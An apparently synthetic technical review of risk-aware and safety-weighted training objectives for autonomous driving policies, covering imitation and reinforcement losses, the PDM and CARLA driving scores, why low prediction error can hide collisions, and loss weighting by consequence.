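# Risk-aware and safety-weighted training objectives for learned control and driving policies

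## How driving policies learn and how their driving is scored

A driving policy is a function that turns what a vehicle observes into an action or a planned path. Engineers traditionally built automated vehicles as a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the move from that design towards networks that learn most or all of the policy from data. Training adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score on a training objective, a formula that scores each version of the policy. Most objectives measure closeness to recorded human driving, or average reward. Risk-aware and safety-weighted objectives change the formula so that crashes and injuries count for more.

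### What a policy takes in and puts out

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small policy of 1.36 million parameters in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Twenty times a second, the policy takes in the last quarter-second of camera images, a laser-scanner map of the surroundings, the car's motion and 25 points marking the lane ahead, and outputs throttle, brake and steering. It learned from about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot.

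NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which joins a language model to a motion generator, is at the other end of the scale. It takes in camera images, a text prompt and the car's path over the past 1.6 seconds, and it outputs a written chain of reasoning and a future path, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports 80,000 hours of driving data for Alpamayo 1.5 and roughly 115,000 for version 2.

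Driving policies now usually output a planned path. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares 17 planners, and all but one produce a path that a separate controller converts into throttle, brake and steering. When such a planner crashes in a test, the cause can therefore be a bad plan or a controller that follows a good plan badly. Policies trained by trial and error vary more in what they output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes some that choose among manoeuvres such as yielding or changing lane, and others that set steering and acceleration directly.

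### Objective, score and goal

The training objective is the formula that training optimises. The evaluation score is the formula researchers use to compare finished policies. The goal is what people want a driver to do: arrive, hurt nobody, obey the rules, and drive smoothly without holding everyone up. No formula in use captures the goal completely, so a policy can improve on the objective or the score while moving away from the goal.

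The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA driving simulator, had to change its score in March 2025 because entrants had found that they could score higher by driving part of the route and then ending the simulation. Every further kilometre risked losing more points to penalties than it earned.

Some benchmarks use human ratings to try to bring their scores closer to the goal of good driving. The WOD-E2E benchmark, as *SimWAM* (2026) describes it, compares a planned path with three reference paths that people have rated from 0 to 10. Developers can also train on the score itself, which makes the training objective and the score less distinct. *FlowR2A* (2026) does roughly this, using benchmark subscores for 8,192 candidate paths in every training scene.

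### The two basic objectives

Imitation learning starts from a recording of N moments, each pairing an observation oᵢ with the expert's action aᵢ. The simplest imitation loss is the average squared error between the policy's action π(oᵢ) and the expert's:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Training minimizes L. Kieto used this squared error for steering and the similar Huber loss for throttle and brake. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, an error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01 whether the road is empty or a cyclist is riding alongside.

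Other policies put out a probability distribution over actions, and training then maximises the log-likelihood of what the expert did:

maximise E[log π(a | o)], averaged over the recorded pairs

The two versions are closely related. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that minimising squared error is the same as maximising log-likelihood when the distribution is a Gaussian with fixed variance. Alpamayo's losses are more complex but follow the same principle, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). One rewards the language model for reproducing recorded reasoning, and the other trains the motion generator to turn random noise into the recorded action. All of these methods assume that the expert acted optimally, as the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states explicitly.

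Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, the environment moves from state sₜ to the next, and a reward function R returns a number at each step. The objective is the expected discounted reward:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards further in the future. If a policy makes ten decisions a second, γ is 0.99 and a crash gives a reward of −100, then a crash five seconds (50 steps) away counts as −100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about −61. A crash ten seconds away counts as about −37. The choice of γ therefore affects safety, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

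*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from Waymo, combines imitation and reinforcement learning by adding their objectives. A weight λ on the imitation log-likelihood sets how strongly the policy should keep to recorded behaviour.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test hands the policy a recorded moment, takes its plan and scores the plan against the recording. The commonest open-loop measure is displacement error, the average distance between planned positions p̂ₜ and recorded positions pₜ at T points in time:

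displacement error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

Open-loop testing takes few resources and is repeatable, but *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found it a poor predictor of how a policy drives. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, so each action changes what it observes next.

The difference matters because small errors can lead a car into situations the expert never recorded, where the policy errs more. Kieto quotes the standard bound, in which a policy that errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states can incur an extra cost that grows with T²ε over T steps. One minute at 20 decisions a second is 1,200 steps. With ε at one in 100,000, the expected number of first mistakes in that minute is about 0.012, but if every step after a mistake is also bad, the expected number of bad steps is about seven. That is a worst case. Kieto's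 own policy drove for hours without a collision, but it was alone on the road, and Kieto presents the result as an observation, not a controlled measurement.

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that is built from real recordings and falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The policy makes one plan for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then follows that plan while all other traffic replays its recorded movements, and the benchmark scores the simulated outcome. *FlowR2A* calls this closed-loop because the controller corrects itself while following the plan. For the policy, however, the test is open-loop, because the policy receives no new observations after planning and other drivers do not react to it.

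### The PDM Score

NAVSIM's score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner. For each scene,

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 for a clean plan, 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user and 0.5 after one with a static object. The car is at fault if it hits something with its front, hits something that has stopped, or makes contact sideways while straddling lanes or off the road. A car running into it from behind generally does not count.
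- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the road, otherwise 1.
- TTC stands for time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both carried on as they are. For a car closing on the one ahead it is the gap divided by the closing speed. The subscore is 0 if, at any moment, holding speed and heading would bring an at-fault collision within one second.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning rates all stay within fixed limits.
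- EP (ego progress) is distance along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner manages safely in the same scene.

A collision with a road user sets the score for the whole scene to zero, regardless of progress. Version 2 of the benchmark also multiplies the score by two more checks, one for driving against traffic (0, 0.5 or 1) and one for running a red light (0 or 1). It doesn't penalize any failure that the human driver in the recording also committed.

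On the standard NAVSIM test, holding the current speed and heading scores 20.6 out of 100, while the recorded human drivers score 94.8. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists the same 94.8 for DriveZero, a camera-based planner trained without human demonstrations. DriveZero scores slightly lower than the humans on collisions (99.0 against 100) but higher on progress (93.1 against 87.5). The humans' perfect collision score may partly reflect how the scenes were chosen, since NAVSIM's designers removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8 out of 1, which includes any scene where the human caused a collision.

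*S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averaged subscores into the formula. For the hold-your-speed baseline, the published column averages (NC 68.0, DAC 57.8, TTC 50.0, C 100, EP 19.4) give 17.9 instead of the correct 20.6. The result is too low because multiplying the averages deducts points twice for a scene in which the car both leaves the road and hits something, although that scene loses its points only once when scored individually.

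### The Driving Score

CARLA's closed-loop score multiplies the percentage of the route completed, R, by a penalty for infractions. In CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the score by a factor p. In CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each adds a coefficient c to a denominator:

version 2.0: R × p₁ × p₂ × …  
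version 2.1: R / (1 + c₁ + c₂ + …)

| Infraction | Factor p (2.0) | Coefficient c (2.1) | Share of score left after one (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 penalize a single infraction almost equally, but their scores differ more as infractions accumulate. For example, a policy might hit one vehicle in the first half of a route and two in the second. Under version 2.0, it scores 50 × 0.6 = 30 if it stops halfway and 100 × 0.6³ = 21.6 if it finishes, so stopping gives the higher score. Under version 2.1, the scores are 29.4 and 32.3, so finishing gives the higher score. Version 2.1 still favors stopping in some cases. A policy with no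 infractions after 95% of the route scores 95 if it stops there, but 59 if it finishes and hits a vehicle in the last 5%.

*SimLingo* (2025) notes that Leaderboard 1.0 had no penalty for low speed, and that most models crawled, which made other traffic much easier to react to. Later versions penalise slow driving. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short CARLA routes, keeps the multiplying factors of version 2.0 but moves speed into a separate efficiency measure. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), this measure compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 checkpoints. Some papers restore the speed penalty. Wang and colleagues report that one model scores 65.89 with the penalty and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own protocol, which also relaxes the time limit, so Driving Scores from different papers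 are not always comparable. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes completed without an infraction.

### One short drive, scored by hand

A car travels at 8 m/s, 14 metres behind another car moving at a steady 5 m/s. In the recording, the human driver slows evenly to 5 m/s over four seconds, covers 26 metres and ends up 8 metres behind the other car. The policy plans to stay at 8 m/s and cover 32 metres in the same four seconds.

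The plan runs ahead of the recording by 0.09, 0.38, 0.84, 1.5, 2.34, 3.38, 4.59 and 6 metres at successive half-second intervals, an average displacement error of 2.4 metres. For the PDM Score, the car hits nothing and stays on the road, so NC and DAC are both 1. It closes 12 metres of the 14-metre gap, leaving 2 metres at a closing speed of 3 m/s. Time to collision is 0.67 seconds, below the one-second limit, so TTC is 0. Speed never changes, so C is 1. If the rule-based planner would have covered 28 metres, EP reaches its ceiling of 1. The score is (0 + 2 + 5)/12, or 58 out of 100. The human, with EP at 26/28, scores 97.

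If the other car is four metres nearer and both paths stay the same, the plan ends in a front collision after 3.3 seconds and its PDM Score drops to 0. The displacement error is still 2.4 metres.

Suppose that in a closed-loop test the policy keeps driving and bumps the car ahead, later runs a red light, and completes 80% of its route. Its Driving Score is 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6 under version 2.0 and 80/(1 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 38.1 under version 2.1. Bench2Drive would count the route as failed.

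### Collision probability, harm and risk

Neither version of the Driving Score depends on how hard the car hits something. A policy that strikes a pedestrian and finishes its route gets 50 in both, whether it was moving at walking pace or at 60 km/h. A policy that drives half the route perfectly and then stops also gets 50. Many training rewards also don't account for the severity of a crash. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that a flat crash penalty treats a minor low-speed bump the same as a high-speed collision with a pedestrian.

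Closing the gap takes two quantities. Collision probability is the chance that a collision happens. Harm is how badly people are hurt if it does, usually the probability of an injury of a stated severity, which researchers estimate from injury curves. Their product is the collision risk:

collision risk = collision probability × harm

Writers on driving often say "collision risk" when they mean only the probability of a collision, but risk also depends on how much harm the collision would do, and the two measures can rank the same plans in opposite orders. For example, a plan with a 2% chance of a slow bump that seriously injures someone one time in a hundred carries a 0.0002 risk of serious injury. A plan with a 0.5% chance of a fast impact that seriously injures someone one time in five carries a risk of 0.001, which is five times as high even though a collision is only a quarter as likely.

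Designers can build these quantities into the training objective in several ways. In imitation learning, they can give some errors or recorded moments more weight in the loss, or add a term that grows as a plan approaches a collision. In reinforcement learning, they can change the reward, or keep it and add a constraint that limits expected safety cost. They can also change how the objective treats the tail of the distribution, for instance by averaging over only the worst fraction α of outcomes, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

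## Why a low prediction error can hide a collision

An imitation loss can be small for a plan that ends in a crash and large for a safe one. This happens for four reasons: the loss does not account for the direction of an error, averaging gives rare events little weight, the policy encounters states that are missing from its training recordings, and the loss penalises safe alternatives to the recorded path.

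### The error ignores direction

Suppose a recorded driver passes a cyclist with 0.4 metres to spare. One plan runs 0.5 metres further from the cyclist than the recording and leaves a gap of 0.9 metres. Another runs 0.5 metres closer and hits the cyclist. Both plans have a displacement error of 0.5 metres and a squared error of 0.25, so training corrects both equally strongly towards the recorded path. A plan that gives the cyclist one metre of extra room has a displacement error of 1 metre, twice that of the plan that hits the cyclist.

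Average squared error also doesn't show whether steering errors cancel out over time. A policy that alternately steers 0.1 too far left and 0.1 too far right wobbles around the recorded path, while one that always steers 0.1 too far left has the same average squared error but ends up off the road.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer in the CARLA simulator for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, an early test of how well prediction error reflects driving performance. The models varied in training data, network and loss, and an automated expert handled throttle and brake. Among the half of the models with the lowest prediction error, the correlation between squared steering error on recorded drives and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Restricting the range in this way tends to weaken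 a correlation. Even so, of two models with similar prediction errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

Prediction error was also a poor guide to choosing a model. The researchers compared variants that differed in one respect, such as the amount of training data, and the variant with the lowest squared error drove best in only 6 of 12 comparisons. In one comparison, a model trained on 5 hours of driving had a lower error than one trained on 25 hours (0.0005 against 0.0007) but completed fewer of its trips (60% against 76%).

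Codevilla and colleagues tried to improve the measure in two ways. They multiplied the steering error by speed, and they summed signed errors over several steps so that a steady drift would count more than a wobble. Neither change correlated with success better than the plain absolute error, which had a correlation of 0.61. Both formulas use only the car's own steering and speed, and no such formula can distinguish the two plans in the example, because it leaves out the cyclist's position.

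### Averaging buries rare events

Take 100,000 recorded frames. In 99,999 of them the plan has a squared error of 0.10, which means it is about 32 centimetres off. In the remaining frame a pedestrian steps out, the recorded driver brakes, and the plan carries on and ends up 5 metres too far ahead, a squared error of 25. The total is

99,999 × 0.10 + 25 = 10,024.9

and the critical frame supplies 25/10,024.9 of it, or about 0.25%. Correcting that frame completely would lower the average loss from 0.10025 to 0.10000. Training can achieve the same reduction by shaving less than half a millimetre off the error in each ordinary frame.

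Squaring at least gives large errors more weight. With absolute error, the critical frame would supply only 0.016% of the total. But large errors are not always the dangerous ones, and Codevilla and colleagues found that absolute error tracked driving success better than squared error did. Changing the mix of training frames helped more. Sampling them evenly across steering angles, so that straight driving no longer dominated, raised success in an unfamiliar town from 36% to 56%, while the squared error hardly changed (0.0065 before, 0.0066 after).

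Real recordings are lopsided in the same way. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that driving straight ahead made up 73.9% of nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives that was then the usual open-loop test for camera-based planners. They built a small network, Ego-MLP, that received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a command such as "turn left", with no camera images or information about other road users. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading planners of the time, and added a new measure, the share of planned paths that cross a kerb or other road edge.

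| Planner | Displacement error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |

The figures average the results for plans of one, two and three seconds. Ego-MLP had the lowest displacement error in the table, although it could not have reacted to a pedestrian. UniAD crossed the road edge about half as often as Ego-MLP, but its displacement error was 11 centimetres higher. With blank images, VAD could not detect any objects. Its displacement error rose by only 9 centimetres, to the same level as UniAD's, but its collision rate rose by almost two-thirds. This shows that a planner can have a low displacement error without using its cameras. Counterfactual tests measure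 this problem more directly, by changing a hazard in the scene and checking whether the plan changes.

Looking only at averages can lead researchers to reject a change that makes one kind of driving much safer. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera planner to recognise the road layout as well as to plan. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% in straight driving. Because turns made up only about 13% of the test, the overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. The overall displacement error also rose, from 0.55 to 0.96 metres.

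A collision count can also mislead if it leaves out other ways to crash. UniAD has an optional last step that bends the planned path away from nearby road users. Li and colleagues found that this step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. A collision term in a training loss can also leave out road-edge crossings.

### The policy meets states its recordings lack

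A policy that has drifted off the expert's path has to get back, but the expert rarely demonstrated how. The loss doesn't reflect this missing skill because it is computed only at positions the expert visited.

Codevilla and colleagues showed this by changing the test data. When they added frames from cameras turned 30 degrees to either side, which look like the view from a car pointing the wrong way, the correlation between squared error and driving success rose from 0.39 to 0.77. Using recordings in which the expert recovered from random steering disturbances instead raised it from 0.39 to 0.54. Prediction error tracked driving success much better once the test data covered mistakes the policy was likely to make.

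Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a more serious conflict on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Each planner gets two kinds of score out of 100. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human's position and heading. The closed-loop score measures collisions, road departures, progress and comfort while the planner drives for 15 seconds.

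| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rule | 38 | 77 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open, learned | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route, but no information about other traffic. It matched human paths best but was among the worst at driving. In one scenario it followed the human's lane correctly at first, but after half a second of simulation it began to extrapolate its own small errors, and it eventually left the road. PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best using a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own, so its score of 92 somewhat overstates how well it drives. The car-following rule lacks this advantage but still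 drove better than every learned planner in the comparison.

PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can rise without its driving improving. It takes the plan from PDM-Closed and lets a network correct only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulated controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, yet the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. When the researchers let the network correct the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

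More recent work addresses the problem by changing the states in the training data. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained a model that predicts a six-second path, follows its own prediction in simulation for two seconds, and then predicts the rest of the recorded path from wherever it has ended up. The loss still measures closeness to the recording, but the model is now trained to return to the recorded path.

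They compared this model with a conventionally trained one at different replanning rates. Each new plan starts from a position that the previous plan produced, so frequent replanning exposes a model to more of its own drift. At a busy junction in Frankfurt, the conventional model's collision rate was 1.43% when it planned once for the whole six seconds and 14.04% when it replanned every half second. The model trained on its own drift had a rate of 5.81% at the half-second interval. The relative improvement was larger at one-second intervals, where the rate fell by 79.5%, from 10.13% to 2.08%. On nuScenes the largest cut was 27.0%, from 2.74% to 2.00%, even though the two models had the same displacement errors at every replanning rate. Surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded movements in these tests and could not brake for the car, so the rates do not carry over to real traffic, but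 the comparison between the two models is fair.

### The loss penalises safe alternatives

There is usually more than one safe way to drive through a scene, but a recording contains only one. In a nuPlan scenario that Dauner and colleagues describe, the car-following rule chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed on the road throughout. It got a high closed-loop score but a low open-loop score. nuPlan's open-loop formula increases the penalty for such differences by giving zero to any scenario in which the error exceeds a threshold. Guan and colleagues list this problem among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree, and note that a different path may be safer than the human's.

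In training, the same weakness can produce a plan that no human would choose. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the middle of a wide road. Half the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. For a policy that outputs a single path at sideways distance x from the centre, the expected squared error is

½(x − 1.5)² + ½(x + 1.5)² = x² + 2.25

The policy has learned x = 0, the average of the two safe paths, which leads straight into the tree. The loss there is 2.25, its minimum, compared with 4.5 for passing safely on either side.

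Policies that output a probability distribution over several paths can avoid this failure, because they can give each side a probability of one half. However, the likelihood loss still does not measure safety. If every recorded driver went left, it penalises any probability placed on the right, whether or not going right was safe.

### Whether safety-aware scores predict driving better

The PDM Score, with its collision and road checks, was partly a response to these criticisms. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether it predicts closed-loop driving performance. They gathered published results for 15 planners, eight of which had both a PDM Score from NAVSIM and a Driving Score from Bench2Drive, the set of short CARLA routes.

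Spearman's ρ is 1 when two measures rank the planners in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and around 0 when they are unrelated. For displacement error, tested on a separate set of seven planners, ρ was −0.36. This is a weak tendency for planners with lower errors to drive better, and it is far from statistically significant (p = 0.43). For the PDM Score and the eight planners below, ρ was 0.90 (p = 0.002).

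| Planner | PDM Score | No at-fault collision (NC) | Progress (EP) | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

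Progress was the best single predictor of the Driving Score, at 0.83, followed by staying on the road at 0.71 and time to collision at 0.59. The collision sub-score was the weakest, at 0.45. The product of the collision, road and progress sub-scores (NC × DAC × EP), which leaves out time to collision and comfort, predicted the ranking as well as the full PDM Score did.

SafeDrive has the most surprising result, ranking third on the PDM Score but fifth on the Driving Score. *SafeDrive* (2026) describes a planner that simulates how nearby road users would respond to each candidate path and estimates which of them would be at risk and when. It scored best of the eight on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Wang and colleagues conclude that it drives too cautiously, so penalties for driving slowly and running out of time lower its closed-loop score.

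Their own figures make that explanation doubtful. SafeDrive's progress score (84.3) is higher than those of VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), the two planners that overtake it. The Driving Scores in the comparison also follow Bench2Drive's more lenient protocol, which omits the slow-driving penalty. SafeDrive may still hesitate in CARLA in ways that NAVSIM's four-second plans do not reveal, but these data cannot establish that.

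The result for displacement error is also shaky. Recalculating ρ from the seven pairs of values printed in the paper gives −0.14, not −0.36. Leaving out the weakest planner, TCP, changes it to +0.37, which would mean that planners with larger errors tend to drive better. None of these values is significant, and the conclusion still holds that displacement error was no use for ranking these planners. The contrast with 0.90 is less certain, because the two calculations use mostly different planners and different versions of the Driving Score. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both. The PDM Score ranks those three correctly, while displacement error ranks them in reverse order.

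With only eight planners, the gap between the correlations for progress (0.83) and collisions (0.45) could easily be due to chance. A standard approximation gives 95% ranges of roughly 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. SafeDrive alone accounts for much of the gap, because the collision correlation rises to 0.67 without it. Collision scores also range only from 97.8 to 99.5, compared with 78.7 to 91.3 for progress, which makes it harder to distinguish good planners from bad ones by their collision scores.

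The data have other weaknesses, several of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The figures come from different papers, and the planners differ in their sensors, networks and training data. The same model's Driving Score can also vary by about five points between runs, which is enough to change the order of several neighbouring planners in the table.

The Driving Score rewards route completion, which gives a measure of progress an advantage in predicting it. Success rate ranks the eight planners in the same order, but it also depends on finishing the route. The study therefore supports the PDM Score as a better guide than displacement error to overall performance in CARLA. It does not show that progress predicts safety better than a collision check does, because it compares neither measure with the number or severity of crashes.

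### When a lower loss does mean fewer failures

The strongest evidence for the ordinary imitation loss comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 84 models of one design, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model predicted the movements of up to eight road users as a sequence of small discrete steps, and the loss was the negative log-likelihood of their actual movements. As the researchers increased training compute, enlarging the model and the dataset together, the loss fell along a smooth curve, and displacement error fell with it.

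They then tested whether the models also drove better. After brief extra training to follow a route, each model drove in 30-second simulations with a mixture of replayed and reactive traffic. Ten times a second, it sampled 128 plans, chose one near the middle of the group with an adjustment for progress, and carried out the plan's first tenth of a second. The researchers tuned the adjustment to make all the models about equally assertive, so that differences in boldness wouldn't skew the comparison. The number of failed simulations fell steadily as pretraining compute rose.

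Baniodeh and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why earlier studies found otherwise. Codevilla, Dauner and others compared models that differed in design, size, inputs and training objective, and any of those differences could affect prediction error and driving quality differently. The Waymo study varied only scale. A larger model of the same design may improve in both ordinary and critical frames, so that the average loss falls along with the error in critical frames, even though those frames contribute almost nothing to the average. A developer deciding whether to enlarge an existing model can therefore learn something from its loss. The study did not test whether the loss can rank models of different designs, and the nuPlan and nuScenes results suggest that it often cannot.

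The definition of failure also limits what the study shows about safety. A simulation counted as failed if the policy caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or much less far along the route than the human driver. The two progress conditions measure resemblance to human driving, which the loss already rewards, and like the loss, they penalise some safe alternatives. The researchers do not report collisions separately, so the fall in failures could come mostly from progress that more closely matches the human driver's.

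Their fitted curve for failures includes a constant that extra compute does not remove. The training loss levels off in a similar way, which they suspect is due to limits in the dataset and in the information the models receive about each scene. They also note that straight driving and other uneventful situations dominate the recordings, and ask whether sampling harder scenarios more often would let a model learn more from less data.

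## Weighting errors and training examples by their consequences

The smallest change that makes a supervised loss reflect safety is to multiply each error by a weight:

L = Σₓ w(x) · error(x)

Here x is a training example, or one road user within it, and w(x) is larger where a mistake would matter more. In the earlier example of 100,000 frames, the one frame in which a pedestrian steps out contributed 0.25% of the total loss. A weight of 400 on that frame raises its contribution from 25 to 10,000, which is about half of the new total.

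Weights shift accuracy from some examples to others. A network that could fit every example perfectly would learn the same thing under any positive weights. Real networks have limited size, data and training time, so they make some errors, and the weights influence where. A weight that depends only on the scene does not change with the direction of the error.

### Weights from the effect on the planner

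Suppose one pedestrian is walking ahead of a car and another behind it. An ordinary forecasting loss treats errors about the two alike, although only the first is likely to affect how the car should drive. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, weight each forecast by how much it changes the controller's output. They run the controller once with everyone's recorded path, which gives the controls u. They then replace the path of road user n with a forecast and run it again. Their model can produce many forecasts, so they draw several, numbered k, and keep the largest difference:

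wₙ = maxₖ ‖u − ûₙᵏ‖₁

Training maximises Σₙ wₙ log q(yₙ | x), where wₙ is the weight for road user n and q is the probability the model gives to the path yₙ that the road user took. If a pedestrian ahead of the vehicle stepped out, and the controller brakes at 0.6 of full force given that path but does not brake given a forecast that the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the weight is 0.6. A pedestrian behind the vehicle has a weight of 0 because no forecast of their path changes the controls.

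In a closed-loop test of this in CARLA, a car drove 200 metres along a road that pedestrians sometimes crossed. A car-following rule set the car's speed from the forecasts.

| Training objective for the forecasts | Collisions in 100 drives | Displacement error (m) | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted likelihood | 11 | 2.09 | 9.97 |
| Weighted by average change in controls | 7 | 2.29 | 8.86 |
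| Weighted by largest change in controls | 1 | 2.14 | 9.46 |
| Error in controls alone, no likelihood | 14 | 3.48 | 10.45 |

The best weighting cut collisions from 11 to 1, although its forecasts were slightly less accurate on average. Chance would produce a gap that wide about once in 200 comparisons, but it could easily explain the drop to 7. A different network, weighted by how strongly an imitation of the planner attended to each pedestrian, reduced collisions only from 11 to 9.

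These weights also exclude anything the controller overlooks. If a controller never reacts to cyclists, every forecast about a cyclist gets a weight of 0.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, applied a similar idea to object detection, but as a metric and not as a training loss. They trained a neural planner on recorded driving to give probabilities for the car's future positions. The metric compares its output given the true objects with its output given the detected ones:

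PKL = Σₜ D_KL( p(xₜ | true objects) ‖ p(xₜ | detected objects) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is 0 when they match. Suppose the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. A phantom vehicle ahead reverses those probabilities, which gives a divergence of 1.76. A phantom pedestrian far from the road changes them to 88% and 12%, which gives a divergence of 0.002.

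The researchers chose 75 scenes in which PKL and the standard nuScenes detection score ranked different sets of errors as more dangerous. Online workers agreed with PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses, though some of their comments suggested they had misunderstood the task. The study did not test whether detectors with better PKL scores lead to safer driving. PKL also counts a change of plan that only causes needless braking.

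Such scores depend on the planner, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) recommends verifying the planner first and comparing only scores from the same planner. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a perception metric that combines how critical it is to detect an object with how severe a collision would be if the detector missed it. This metric is closer to collision risk but, like the planner-based scores, it is not a training loss.

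### Weights from distance and time to collision

Distance and time to collision are simpler sources of weights. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, started from the focal loss, a standard loss for detectors:

−α (1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability the detector gives to a pedestrian who is really there, and α is a constant. The factor (1 − p)^γ, usually with γ = 2, shrinks the loss for pedestrians the detector already finds easily. Lyssenko and colleagues replaced γ with γ − κ, where κ runs from 0 for an irrelevant pedestrian to 1 for a highly critical one:

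κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3, with κ_d = 1 − (d / d_max)²

The term κ_d depends on the distance d, and κ_c applies the same formula to the worst-case time to collision, which is the earliest time at which the car and the pedestrian could reach the same place.

For a pedestrian detected with p = 0.7, raising κ from 0 to 1 increases the factor from 0.09 to 0.3, which makes the loss 3.3 times as large. At p = 0.1, the factor only rises from 0.81 to 0.9. The extra weight therefore goes mainly to critical pedestrians whom the detector already partly recognises. Those it misses almost completely get little extra weight, because the focal loss hardly discounts them even at κ = 0.

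The researchers trained two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, with both the ordinary and the modified loss, and tested them on nuScenes recordings. The test contained 159 critical pedestrians, those within 20 metres and 1.7 seconds of a possible collision. With the modified loss, RetinaNet found about 144 of them instead of 140, and FCOS found 151 instead of 146. Overall precision, the share of detections that were correct, barely changed. The study did not include a driving test.

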